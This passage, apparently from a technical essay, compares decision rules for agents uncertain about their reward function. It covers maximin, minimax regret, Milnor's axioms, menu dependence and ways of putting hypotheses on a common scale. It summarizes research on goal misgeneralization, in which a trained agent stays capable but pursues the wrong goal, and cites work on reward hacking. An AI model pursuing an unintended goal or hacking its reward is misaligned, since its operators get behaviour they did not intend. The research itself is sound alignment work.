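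Puppe and Schlag credit the rule to Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). At the time, the main rule for deciding without probabilities was maximin, which Abraham Wald had recommended to statisticians. Charles Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, quotes Savage's complaint that maximin is "ultrapessimistic" and can lead people to ignore any amount of relevant evidence.

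Suppose a doctor has trial data comparing two treatments, and both might be worthless. If they are, no decision rule cures anybody, so every rule has the same worst case and maximin gives the doctor no reason to look at the data. Regret is zero in that case because nothing better was available, so minimax regret depends on the cases where the treatments differ. According to Manski, minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average result in common balanced trials.

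Puppe and Schlag give a similar example from business. A firm with a unit cost of 1 must set a whole-number price from 0 to 4 without knowing its rival's price, and there is one customer, who will pay up to 4. Any price from 1 to 4 earns nothing in the worst case, so maximin ranks those four prices equally. Minimax regret picks 3, which forgoes at most 0.5 of profit. A price of 1 forgoes 2 if the rival charges 4.

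Regret also has a meaningful zero, which matters when an agent wants to weight some hypotheses more than others. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, give each possible state a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it counts as possible, and the weights need not sum to 1. They ask that a state with weight 0 have no influence, and that raising a state's weight never move the decision away from the best option in that state. Weighted minimax regret always meets both conditions, while weighted maximin often violates at least one.

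The running example shows both failures. If A has weight 1 and B has weight 0, every weighted return under B is 0, so all three policies have a lowest weighted return of 0. Maximin cannot separate them, even though only A is possible. Weighted regret picks bold, the best policy under A. If B's weight is 0.5, the lowest weighted returns are 2.5 for safe, 0.5 for bold and 3 for wait, so maximin picks wait, the best policy under B. Raising B's weight to 1 makes maximin pick safe instead. Because the returns are positive, a larger weight raises the weighted returns under B, which makes them less likely to be the lowest.

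### Milnor's axioms

Milnor's comparison of decision rules shows which property minimax regret gains over maximin and which it gives up. The rows of his tables are options and the columns are states of nature, which correspond here to policies and reward hypotheses. Column linearity requires that adding a constant to every entry in one column leave the ranking of the rows unchanged. In other words, offsets should not matter. Maximin violates this requirement, as B's shift by 10 showed, and minimax regret satisfies it. But minimax regret violates row adjunction, which requires that adding a new row leave the ranking of the old rows unchanged. Economists usually call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

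| Axiom | What it requires | Maximin | Minimax regret | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column linearity | Adding a constant to one hypothesis's returns changes no ranking | No | Yes | Yes |
| Row adjunction | Adding a policy changes no ranking among the old ones | Yes | No | Yes |
| Special row adjunction | The same, if the new policy is not strictly best under any hypothesis | Yes | Yes | Yes |
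| Column duplication | Listing a hypothesis twice changes no ranking | Yes | Yes | No |

Each of the three rules fails exactly one of these four axioms.

Column linearity lets us subtract each hypothesis's best return from its column, so the table holds each regret with a minus sign and the highest entry in every column is 0. Milnor's argument for maximin then applies, and maximin on this table is minimax regret. He adds rows that rearrange the entries of existing rows and uses Symmetry to show that the order of a row's entries doesn't matter. He then uses further axioms to show that only the highest and lowest entries matter, and finally that only the lowest does. No added row has an entry above 0, so the weaker axiom of special row adjunction is enough.

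Puppe and Schlag think column linearity has little intuitive appeal and follow Herman Chernoff, who replaced it in 1954 with an independence axiom about unavoidable risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a storm keeps the robot indoors whatever it has chosen, an outcome worth 0 under A and 20 under B. The expected returns become (3, 12.5) for safe, (5, 10.5) for bold and (1.5, 13) for wait. Maximin now picks bold instead of safe, although the robot's choice matters only if there is no storm, and the returns in that case are the same as before. The storm halves every regret, so minimax regret still picks safe. The storm has the effect of an offset even though the reward functions are unchanged.

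A rule that satisfies both column linearity and row adjunction cannot be cautious. When the menu has only safe and bold, column linearity lets us subtract 6 from the returns under A and 1 from those under B without changing the ranking. Safe becomes (0, 4) and bold becomes (4, 0). Swapping the labels of the hypotheses now swaps the two policies, so symmetry requires a tie, and row adjunction extends the tie to every larger menu. The rule therefore trades one unit under A for one unit under B, as an average with equal weights does.

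That average fails column duplication. Safe and bold both total 11, but listing B twice gives safe 16 and bold 12. An agent with credences avoids the problem by splitting B's credence between the two copies. A 2010 set of slides on games against nature from Delft University of Technology favors equal-weight averaging because it treats row adjunction as particularly important and column duplication as not important at all.

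### A policy that changes the choice without being chosen

Suppose the agent gains a fourth policy, rash, which returns 13 under A and 0 under B. The best return under A rises from 10 to 13, so every old policy's regret under A rises by 3. The largest regret is now 7 for safe, 5 for bold (unchanged), 10 for wait, and 6 for rash. The agent therefore switches from safe to bold, even though it does not choose rash. The table gives the largest regrets for this and two other additions.

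| Returns of the added policy | safe | bold | wait | Added policy | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | 7 | – | safe |
| (13, 0) | 7 | 5 | 10 | 6 | bold |
| (0, 13) | 8 | 12 | 7 | 10 | wait |
| (9, 1.5) | 4 | 5 | 7 | 4.5 | safe |

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) proves that adding a suitable new option can turn any option that is best in one scenario into the minimax-regret choice. In the paper's example, the new option does so well in that scenario that regret there becomes the largest concern, but it does badly enough elsewhere that the agent rejects it.

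Adding a policy to the available set can therefore reintroduce an offset specific to one hypothesis. Adding rash has the same effect on the comparison of the old policies as subtracting 3 from all their returns under A. But this offset depends on which policies are available in the agent's environment, not on where someone set the zero of the reward function.

The last row of the table shows a limit on this effect. The policy worth (9, 1.5) is undominated, but it is not the best under either hypothesis, so adding it does not change the regret of the others. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) states the corresponding axiom for choices from menus. If the old menu contains an optimal option in every state, adding options either leaves the choice among the old ones unchanged or moves it entirely to the new ones. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that dominated options therefore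 cannot affect minimax regret. This rules out the decoy effect, in which an option looks better beside a clearly worse one.

Measuring from the worst return under each hypothesis instead of the best also cancels offsets, but it loses this protection. Puppe and Schlag call this rule maximin joy. In the example, the gains over the worst return are (3, 4) for safe, (7, 0) for bold and (0, 5) for wait, so the rule picks safe. Adding a useless policy worth (3, −10) raises the gains under B by 11, and the rule switches to bold. Many environments contain a disastrous policy, and its exact return would then affect the choice among sensible ones.

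The example with rash assumes that the agent must commit to one policy. If it can randomize, then before rash is available it follows safe with probability 5/8 and bold with probability 3/8, which lowers its largest expected regret from 4 to 2.5. Once rash is available, the agent does best by mixing safe and rash equally, so rash is no longer irrelevant. A policy worth (13, −4) in place of rash would still be irrelevant, because the agent would never use it, but adding it would lower the probability of following safe from 5/8 to 1/4.

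*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) presents mixing treatments as an advantage for a planner who treats a whole population. Suppose treatment A cures half of all patients and treatment B cures between 20% and 90%. Maximin gives everyone A. Minimax regret gives B to 4/7 of the patients, which limits the loss whether B turns out better or worse than A.

### Whether dependence on the menu is irrational

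Chernoff considered this dependence a very serious objection. He thought an undesirable option should not influence the choice among the remaining ones. Manski notes that Chernoff gave no argument beyond that intuition, which Ken Binmore and other modern decision theorists share. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) shows formally that this dependence prevents any single preference order from describing a regret minimizer. In its example, a player named Ida is indifferent among three of her four actions, but when one of the three becomes unavailable, she strictly prefers one of the remaining two.

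Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that consistency axioms alone are not a sound basis for judging a decision rule, because the context of the decision matters. Manski wrote in 2011 that violating such an axiom matters only if it harms welfare. A unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, because a policy that dominated it would have no more regret under any hypothesis and would therefore also minimize maximum regret, so the choice would not be unique. Dominitz and Manski likewise distinguish theories that value consistency across hypothetical choices for its own sake from theories meant to improve actual decisions.

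There is also a direct reason for regret to change when rash becomes available. Manski describes maximum regret as a measure of how much a decision suffers from the decision maker's ignorance. If A is true, an agent that plays safe because it doesn't know this loses 4 if bold is the best alternative, and 7 if rash is available. On this view, rash is relevant even if the agent is right to reject it.

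This defence is convincing for a single decision with a fixed menu, but weaker when other people can change the menu. Someone who wants the agent to play wait could offer it a policy worth (0, 13), expecting it to decline. A similar problem arises when decisions unfold over time. Suppose rash must begin immediately, while the agent can choose among the other policies one step later. The agent initially plans to play bold. One step later, rash is no longer available, and if the agent recalculates regret using only the remaining policies, it switches to safe without having learned anything.

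*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (2015) discusses whether forgone opportunities should stay in the menu. A consequentialist agent, which cares only about what can still happen, would remove them and then abandon its plan. Keeping them in the calculation preserves the plan but lets an impossible option affect the decision. In such cases inconsistency can affect welfare, which is the test Manski uses.

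Savage himself later turned against minimax rules. In the preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972), he lists them among the "ill-founded" devices of statisticians who define probability by long-run frequency. By then he thought personal probabilities should guide such decisions.

### Training on tasks with different best returns

Regret is especially useful when some situations offer little reward to any policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies its use in training, where the uncertainty is about which environment the agent will face. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent remains capable in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In the main example, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top left corner. Going to the corner earns nearly as much reward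 in training as going to the cheese, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead.

Suppose an adversary picks the training mazes. If it minimizes the mouse's return, it can always pick a maze where walls block the cheese, and the mouse learns nothing because every policy earns 0 there. This maze is like a hypothesis whose returns lie below all the others. Regret in it is zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret instead picks mazes where the mouse could have reached the cheese but went to the corner.

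Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax-regret optimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze, and in any mixture of mazes at deployment. This holds because the policy can observe which maze it is in, so some policy has zero regret in every maze. Ordinary training on average return has no such guarantee, because a policy that pursues the wrong goal may lose little on average. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the two goals conflict in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training mazes, that policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ on average across them.

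The guarantee is weaker for an agent with several reward hypotheses, because the agent cannot observe which one is true. In the three-policy example, the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 4, or 2.5 with randomization. The proof also assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in the mazes where the goals conflict, and an agent with reward uncertainty has no such reward.

The experiments used three 15-by-15 gridworlds. In one the cheese is usually in the corner, in another it usually lies on a dish, and in the third the mouse collects keys to open chests. Across training runs, the true and wrong goals conflicted in between 0.001% and 10% of levels, with 0% and 100% as baselines. The experimenters tested each policy on 256 levels where the goals conflict.

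Ordinary training sampled levels from a fixed distribution. PLR, a regret-based method, stored high-regret levels and replayed them, and ACCEL, another regret-based method, also made small edits to those levels. Ordinary training needed conflicts in about 10% of levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key tasks, and in about 1% of levels in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of levels had conflicts. ACCEL with exact best returns was robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share of conflict levels tested, down to one level in 100,000.

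These comparisons show an advantage over training on average return. The case against training on worst-case return is theoretical. An appendix shows that it too can lead to goal misgeneralization when the best achievable return on some levels is low. The regret methods also need a way to find levels where the goals conflict. In the main experiments, their edits never created such levels, so the methods could not learn from conflicts unless the original levels contained some. A variant whose edits could create these levels prevented goal misgeneralization even when none of the original levels contained a conflict.

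### Computing the best return

Measuring regret requires the best return under every hypothesis, and finding each one means solving a separate planning problem. Brown and Niekum's Breakout experiment used 100,000 reward hypotheses, so exact regret would require 100,000 optimal policies. Measuring gains over a demonstrator only requires multiplying the demonstrator's 65 feature counts by each hypothesis's weights.

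An error in the estimated best return under a hypothesis acts as a new offset, because it changes every policy's regret under that hypothesis by the same amount. If the agent overestimates the best return under A by 2, the largest regrets become 6 for safe, 5 for bold and 9 for wait, so the agent picks bold. Underestimating the best return under B by 2 leads to the same choice. Equal errors under both hypotheses don't change the choice, but learning algorithms are unlikely to make equal errors, since good policies are harder to find under some reward functions than others.

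Abdel Sadek and colleagues observed this problem in the key task. They compared the exact best return in each level, computed with a graph algorithm, to an estimate based on the highest return the agent had achieved in that level. The conflicting levels have 10 keys and only 3 chests, while most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so the agent rarely earns a high return in the conflicting levels by chance. The estimate is then too low, regret looks small, and the adversary passes over the levels that would teach the right goal. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest training a separate policy to estimate the best return, or using the predictions of a learned value function.

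## Putting the hypotheses on a common scale

Computing regret removes each hypothesis's offset but not its scale. In the three-policy example, the regrets under hypotheses A and B are (4, 1) for safe, (0, 5) for bold and (7, 0) for wait, so the agent picks safe, whose largest regret is 4. Doubling every return under A makes the largest regrets 8 for safe, 5 for bold and 14 for wait, and the agent picks bold. Multiplying every return under B by 10 instead makes them 10, 50 and 7, and the agent picks wait. If B's returns are unchanged, the agent picks safe only when A's returns are multiplied by a factor between 1/7 and 1.25.

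### Scales can justify a policy just as offsets can

Take any undominated policy $\pi^*$ that has positive regret under every hypothesis. Divide all regrets under hypothesis $i$ by the regret of $\pi^*$ there:

$$\mathrm{Reg}'_i(\pi) = \frac{\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi)}{\mathrm{Reg}_i(\pi^*)}.$$

Under each hypothesis, the divisor is the same for every policy, so dividing by it only changes that hypothesis's scale. The policy $\pi^*$ then has a regret of 1 under every hypothesis. Any other policy fails to beat $\pi^*$ under at least one hypothesis, so its regret there is at least 1. Since no policy can have a maximum regret below 1, $\pi^*$ is a minimax-regret choice.

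Among the three original policies, only safe has positive regret under both hypotheses. To illustrate the argument with another policy, we add brisk, which returns 9 under A and 1.5 under B.

| Policy | Regrets as written | Divided by safe's regrets | Divided by brisk's regrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| safe | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (4, 0.22) |
| bold | (0, 5) | (0, 5) | (0, 1.11) |
| wait | (7, 0) | (1.75, 0) | (7, 0) |
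| brisk | (1, 4.5) | (0.25, 4.5) | (1, 1) |
| Minimax regret picks | safe | safe | brisk |

The division is impossible for bold and wait, because each has zero regret under one hypothesis. A large enough factor on that hypothesis has the same effect, as with the factor of 2 on A for bold. If the agent can randomize among the original three policies, its choice approaches bold as the factor on A grows but never reaches it. At a factor of 10, it follows safe with probability 5/44 and bold otherwise.

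An agent that minimizes regret therefore needs a rule for converting a loss under A into an equivalent loss under B.

### Fixing the length of the weight vector

With linear rewards, the simplest rule divides each hypothesis's weights by their length, measured either by the sum of absolute values or by the Euclidean length:

$$\lVert w\rVert_1 = \sum_j |w_j| \qquad\text{or}\qquad \lVert w\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

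Brown and Niekum used the sum in their Breakout experiment, rescaling the weights each time their sampler proposed a new hypothesis. One advantage of this rule over the alternatives below is that it doesn't depend on which policies are available, so adding a policy never changes a hypothesis's unit.

The worst-case choice depends on the units of the features. Suppose safe, bold and wait are three plans for a delivery robot, and the features are the crates it delivers and the hours of battery it has left at the end of the day. Safe delivers 7 crates and leaves 5 hours, bold delivers 19 and leaves 1, and wait delivers none and leaves 6. Hypothesis A gives weight 0.5 to each feature, and hypothesis B gives weight 1 to the battery and 0 to the crates. Each set of weights sums to 1. With these weights, the returns match those in the example, and the agent picks safe.

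Now suppose the warehouse counts parcels, with two parcels to a crate. To express the same preferences, A's weights must be 0.25 per parcel and 0.5 per hour, which sum to 0.75. Rescaling them to sum to 1 multiplies A's returns by 4/3 and leaves B's unchanged. The largest regrets become 5.3 for safe, 5 for bold and 9.3 for wait, so the agent picks bold. If we keep the crates but rescale the weights to Euclidean length 1, A's weights become 0.71 each, its returns rise by a factor of 1.41, and the agent again picks bold.

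In Breakout, the features are the activations of a neural network's last hidden layer, which have no natural unit. Halving one activation everywhere and doubling its weight would leave every reward the same but change the length of the weight vector.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) involved the same choice, with people in place of hypotheses. The researchers asked 26 respondents to compare pairs of possible results of an allocation system. Each result listed six outcomes: life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the miles each heart travels. Respondents could choose one result or say the two were too close to call. After each respondent had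 answered about 40 questions, an algorithm had narrowed down the ratios between that person's weights on the six outcomes. The answers don't determine the length of the weight vector, so the researchers fixed it.

They also rescaled each outcome to run from 0 to 1. The ranges are listed in the instructions they gave to language models, which they tested as an alternative way to predict people's answers. Life years run from 5 to 22, one-year survival on the waiting list from 50% to 100%, and distance from 0 to 1,000 miles. The average weights were 0.37 for life years, 0.28 for waiting-list survival and 0.04 for miles. These weights depend on the chosen ranges as well as on people's values. With a range of 0 to 2,000 miles, the same respondents would have had larger weights on distance.

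Changing a range changes a single respondent's weights but not the choices they imply. It can change the choices implied by an average across respondents. Suppose one respondent cares only about life years and another gives equal weight to the ranges of life years and survival. If each respondent's weights sum to 1, their average values a life year at 8.8 percentage points of survival. Doubling the range of life years lowers this to 7.4 points. The weight per year halves for the first respondent but falls by only a third for the second, so the first has less influence on the average. With the original ranges, scaling each respondent's weights to Euclidean length 1 instead gives 7.1 points.

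In an appendix, Zilberstein and colleagues acknowledge that averaging "requires fixing a common normalization", and they average vectors of Euclidean length 1. Their validation test could not show whether this was the right choice. They gave each respondent ten further comparisons, and the fitted weights predicted 76% of the answers. Multiplying one respondent's weights by 10 would leave the predictions unchanged but would make that respondent count ten times as much in the average.

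The choice of zero also affects the ratios the study reports. The current American allocation policy scores 0.308 on the average utility function, and the best allocation possible with hindsight scores 0.466, a ratio of 0.66. The researchers' own policy has a ratio of 0.95. Adding 0.1 to every utility would raise the first ratio to 0.72 without changing any rankings.

Euclidean length does have a justification in one special case, which follows from another of the study's appendices. Suppose every outcome vector of length 1 with no negative entries is achievable. The best return for a person with weights $u$ of length 1 is then exactly 1, and the regret from choosing the outcome that would suit weights $\hat u$ is

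$$1 - \hat u^\top u = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat u - u\rVert_2^2.$$

If allocation policies filled a sphere, weight vectors of equal length would have equal best returns, and regret would measure how far apart the two vectors are. Real allocation policies do not fill a sphere, so the best returns for two people with equally long weight vectors can differ greatly.

### Dividing by the range of returns

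Another approach takes the unit from what is at stake in the decision. It divides the regrets under each hypothesis by the gap between the best and worst available returns:

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} J_i(\pi')}.$$

Scaled regret is now 0 for each hypothesis's best policy and 1 for its worst, whatever the units of the features or rewards. In the example, the range of returns is 7 under A and 5 under B. The largest scaled regret is 4/7 for safe and 1 for both bold and wait, so the agent picks safe. Doubling A's returns also doubles their range, so it no longer affects the choice.

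Unlike unscaled regret, scaled regret depends on the worst return. Suppose the agent gains a disastrous policy worth 0 under A and −14 under B, worse than every other policy under both hypotheses. The range of returns grows to 10 under A and 20 under B. Safe's largest scaled regret falls from 0.57 to 0.40, but bold's falls from 1 to 0.25 because its only regret is under B, so the agent switches to bold. Maximin joy, which measures gains over the worst return, had the same weakness.

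The agent could remove dominated policies before measuring the ranges. This fails if the disastrous policy is slightly better than the others under one hypothesis. A policy worth 10.1 under A and −14 under B is undominated, so it stays. The ranges become 7.1 and 20. The largest scaled regret is then 0.58 for safe and 0.25 for bold, so the agent again picks bold.

Range scaling also has trouble when only two policies are available. If two hypotheses rank them in opposite orders, the policies tie, however severe one of the possible mistakes is. On the ten-step Lavaland map, the straight route beats the detour by 1.7 if lava is harmless and loses to it by 3.3 if lava is ruinous. If these are the only two routes, the ranges are 1.7 and 3.3, so each route has a scaled regret of 0 under one hypothesis and 1 under the other. The agent is therefore indifferent between them, and would remain indifferent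 if ruinous lava had weight −5,000 instead of −5.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

The range depends only on the two extreme policies. The standard deviation uses all of them. For $k$ policies, the variance of the returns under hypothesis $i$ can be written as a sum over pairs:

$$\sigma_i^2 = \frac{1}{k^2}\sum_{a<b}\big(J_i(\pi_a)-J_i(\pi_b)\big)^2.$$

Dividing each hypothesis's returns by $\sigma_i$ therefore gives all hypotheses the same total squared difference between policies. Suppose one hypothesis gives a return of 1 to five of ten policies and 0 to the rest, while another gives 1 to one policy and 0 to the other nine. Both have a range of 1, but the first distinguishes 25 pairs of policies and has variance 0.25, while the second distinguishes only 9 pairs and has variance 0.09. After dividing by the standard deviation, the gap between a good and a bad policy is 2 under the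 first hypothesis and 3.3 under the second, so the hypothesis that distinguishes fewer pairs has more influence on how each of those pairs is compared.

Geometrically, subtracting the mean from the returns under one hypothesis gives a vector with one coordinate per policy. Its length is proportional to the standard deviation of the returns. Equal-variance scaling gives all the vectors the same length before the agent weights them by credence and adds them.

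The standard deviations in the example are about 2.87 under A and 2.16 under B. Adding the policy worth (0, −14) raises them to 3.70 and 8.02. The table shows the largest regrets before and after this addition.

| Regrets divided by | safe, bold, wait before | Picks | safe, bold, wait after | Picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4, 5, 7 | safe | 4, 5, 7 | safe |
| Range | 0.57, 1, 1 | safe | 0.40, 0.25, 0.70 | bold |
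| Standard deviation | 1.40, 2.31, 2.44 | safe | 1.08, 0.62, 1.89 | bold |

Averaging the scaled returns by credence has the same problem. With credences of 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B, safe has the higher average before the addition and bold has the higher average after it.

The main arguments for equal variance come from philosophers who study moral uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which moral theory is correct. A moral theory's values, like a reward function's returns, have no fixed zero or unit if they express only preferences between gambles. Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, credit the case for equal variance to MacAskill's 2014 thesis and a 2013 note by Cotton-Barratt. They start from a principle they call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence, not on the scale of its values. In one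 version of this principle, every theory gets the same budget for voting on actions. Ecoffet and Lehman prove that, under certain assumptions, letting each theory spend its budget on choosing a scale and offset for its values, instead of voting directly, leads to a form of equal-variance scaling. Since the resulting rule maximizes a weighted sum of the theories' values, its choices satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

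The argument that each hypothesis should have influence in proportion to its credence supports scaling hypotheses to equal variance before averaging them. It does not carry over to minimax regret, which ignores credences even after the same scaling, so a hypothesis with a credence of 1% has as much influence as one with 99%.

### Agents that learn with equal variance

The philosophical arguments concern a single choice from a list of options. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that a reinforcement learning agent makes many small choices, so they first had to decide which options the variance should cover. They let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the expected future value under theory $i$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the agent's compromise policy. With $k$ actions and $\mu_i(s)$ as the average of $Q_i(s,a)$ over them, the variance is

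$$\sigma_i^2 = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_a \big(Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

where the expectation runs over the states the agent encounters. The agent measures theory $i$'s values in the unit $u_i = \sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then takes the action with the highest credence-weighted total,

$$\sum_i \frac{p_i}{u_i}\,Q_i(s,a),$$

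where $p_i$ is the credence in theory $i$. (Their own formula also subtracts $\mu_i(s)$ from each value, which doesn't change the choice because it is the same for every action.)

This definition is circular because each theory's unit depends on the agent's behaviour, which depends on the units. The variances settled in all of Ecoffet and Lehman's experiments, but they also construct an environment in which the variances can't settle. Changing the credences changes the policy and therefore the variances, so more credence in one theory can change the unit of another. Ecoffet and Lehman train a separate model to predict the variances from the credences, so that a designer can adjust credences without retraining.

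They tested the method on gridworld versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading toward $X$ people, and the agent can stand on a switch to divert it toward one person. The utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, so it gives −1 to switching and $-X$ to doing nothing. The deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes, so it gives −1 to switching and 0 to doing nothing. The agent became more willing to switch as $X$ increased, which was possible because the method averages the variance over states. If it divided by the standard deviation in each state separately, the normalized gap between the two actions would always be 2 under both theories, and the agent would follow the theory with more credence for any $X$ above 1.

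In another version, the agent could also push a large man onto the track. The utilitarian values were −1 for pushing, −2 for diverting the trolley toward two people, and $-X$ for doing nothing. The deontological values, in the same order, were −4, −1 and 0. When the credences were fairly similar, the agent diverted the trolley, which neither theory ranked first when $X$ was above 1. One would hope for this behaviour from a compromise between theories.

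The last version added a doomsday action worth −300 under the utilitarian theory and −10 under the deontological one. The agent never chose it, but adding it made the agent do nothing in many cases where it had previously switched. The cause is the same as with the policy worth (0, −14). Doomsday increases the utilitarian variance much more than the deontological one, so after normalization, letting the trolley hit $X$ people counts for less under the utilitarian theory. In a single decision with $X = 10$, adding doomsday raises the credence in the utilitarian theory above which the agent switches from 50% to about 77%.

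Ecoffet and Lehman note that removing the dominated action would fix this case, but they see no obvious way to extend this to more complicated ones. They leave the problem to future work and suggest that it may have no complete solution. Their experiments use two theories in small gridworlds, with values chosen to bring out each effect. The results show that the weakness exists and affects trained agents, but not how often it would matter elsewhere.

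### Dividing by the gap from a reference policy to the best

The unit can also come from a reference policy, such as standing still. The agent divides each regret by the reference policy's regret under the same hypothesis:

$$\frac{\max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi)}{\max_{\pi'} J_i(\pi') - J_i(\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The best policy scores 0 and the reference scores 1, so the score is the share of the possible improvement over the reference that the policy gives up. A policy worse than the reference scores above 1. Adding a constant to the rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change the score.

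If the reference returns 2 under A and 0 under B, the gaps between the best return and the reference's are 8 and 6. The largest scaled regrets are then 0.50 for safe, 0.83 for bold and 0.88 for wait. The agent picks safe, and adding the disastrous policy doesn't change this, because that policy affects neither the best returns nor the reference's.

Unlike range scaling, this method preserves how bad lava is. Standing still on dirt for ten steps returns 1 under both Lavaland hypotheses, and the best possible return exceeds that by 5.3 if lava is harmless and 3.6 if it is ruinous. The detour's worst-case scaled regret is 0.32 and the straight route's is 0.92, so the robot takes the detour. If ruinous lava had weight −5,000, the straight route's scaled regret would be about 1,388. Regret is divided by what the robot could gain over standing still, and worse lava doesn't change that gain as long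 as a detour exists.

The choice of reference causes two problems. First, by the proof above, if the reference is an undominated policy that the agent can carry out and that has positive regret under every hypothesis, it is itself a minimax-regret choice. A designer who uses safe as the reference therefore gets safe. Second, the formula fails when the reference is the best policy under some hypothesis, because the gap is then zero. Bold cannot be the reference, since nothing beats it under A. If the gap is small but not zero, regret under that hypothesis largely determines the decision. For example, a reference worth 9.9 under A and 0 under B has a gap of 0.1 under A, so safe's scaled regret under A is 40 and the agent picks bold.

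If the Lavaland map has no detour and lava has weight −10, the straight route falls 4.7 below standing still, as calculated earlier. Standing still is then the best policy under the ruinous hypothesis, so the scaled regret is undefined for exactly the hypothesis that gives the robot a reason not to move. Adding a small constant to the denominator, like the $\varepsilon$ in Ecoffet and Lehman's rule, would not help much. In their rule, a theory with zero variance is indifferent between all actions, so it has no preference to magnify. Here the straight route has a positive regret, and dividing it by a tiny number would let the ruinous hypothesis control the decision.

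*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses a different unit, the standard deviation of the rewards that the reference policy collects. Adding policies does not affect this unit, and neither does changing the lava weight if the reference policy never encounters lava. However, if a hypothesis gives nearly the same reward to everything the reference policy does, the standard deviation is close to zero, and dividing by it greatly magnifies that hypothesis's rewards.

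### Whether differences in size are information

Range and variance scaling both assume that a hypothesis should not get more influence just because its numbers are larger. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) disagree in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*. They describe a firefighting robot that can help in only one of two rooms before the firefighters arrive. One person has collapsed in the right room. Four people live in the left room, but there is only a 50% chance that they are home. The utilitarian theory gives −1 to the left room and −2 to the right. The deontological theory, which treats saving a person in immediate danger as an absolute duty, gives −10,000 to the left room and −1,000 to the right.

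They argue that such differences in size "cannot be simply 'normalised away'" because they are part of the theories' content. For example, international law forbids torture whatever the consequences, so a theory that includes this rule must assign a very large penalty to breaking it. Equal-variance scaling makes the gap between the rooms the same under both theories, so a duty worth 9,000 counts no more than a difference of one expected life.

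Keeping the numbers also lets a theory with very little credence determine the choice, which Szabo and colleagues consider unacceptable. If the robot has 99% credence in the utilitarian theory and 1% in the deontological one, the expected values are about −101 for the left room and −12 for the right, so the deontological theory determines the choice. Szabo and colleagues prove that this can happen at any credence above zero. A theory with credence $p$ always determines the ranking by expected value if its smallest gap between any two actions is more than $(1-p)/p$ times the largest gap under the other theories. At 1% credence, that factor is 99. They prove a similar result for maximin, which ignores credences. They respond by changing how the agent combines the theories, leaving the numbers as they are.

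Their formal results assume that the theories already share a zero and a unit, which would make further normalization a mistake. But the two sides disagree about this assumption, and the paper does not explain how to obtain such numbers. Szabo and colleagues describe the deontological values as a numerical proxy for the force of the obligations. Values of −100 and −10 would also represent a strong duty, and with those numbers the robot would choose the left room.

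Differences in reward size can also come from the method that produced the numbers. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) combines a handwritten reward function with one that an algorithm inferred from the state of a simulated kitchen. The handwritten function gives 1 for a cake. The algorithm inferred a reward of about 0.1 from the presence of a cake in the kitchen. Both functions favor baking another cake, and nothing suggests that one expresses a desire ten times stronger than the other. If the agent added them, the handwritten one would dominate unless somebody chose a balancing factor by hand.

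Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose mixing behaviours instead. They simulate some trajectories from an agent that pursues the first reward and some from an agent that pursues the second, then infer a reward function that explains the mixture. Multiplying an input reward by 10 leaves its optimal behaviour unchanged, so it has little effect on the inferred reward. It still has some effect because the simulated agents choose noisily, and larger rewards make their choices more consistent.

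Lavaland offers a better case for treating the sizes of weights as information. The harmless and ruinous hypotheses both give +1 for the target and +0.1 for dirt, so a lava weight of −5 means one step on lava cancels five steps on the target. Multiplying all the ruinous hypothesis's weights by 10 would raise the target's weight to 10, and dividing by that weight would undo the change. This requires a feature that matters equally to Alice under every hypothesis. If one hypothesis gives the target weight 1 and another gives it weight 2, she may value the target twice as much under the second, or the second may use a unit of reward half as large. Under each hypothesis, she would behave the same way whichever explanation is correct.

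Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that finding a common scale may be difficult but not impossible, and that people could supply it, either by stating values directly or by saying what an uncertain agent should do. Alice could say how likely ruinous lava would have to be before she wanted the robot to take the detour. With the original returns, an agent that maximizes expected value switches to the detour when its credence in ruinous lava reaches 34%. If Alice would want it to switch at 10%, the loss from driving through ruinous lava must be 15.3 instead of 3.3, so the ruinous hypothesis's returns must be multiplied by about 4.6. But her answer may also reflect her own caution about risk, in which case a maximin or minimax-regret agent using the new scale would count that caution twice.

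## Rules that need no common scale

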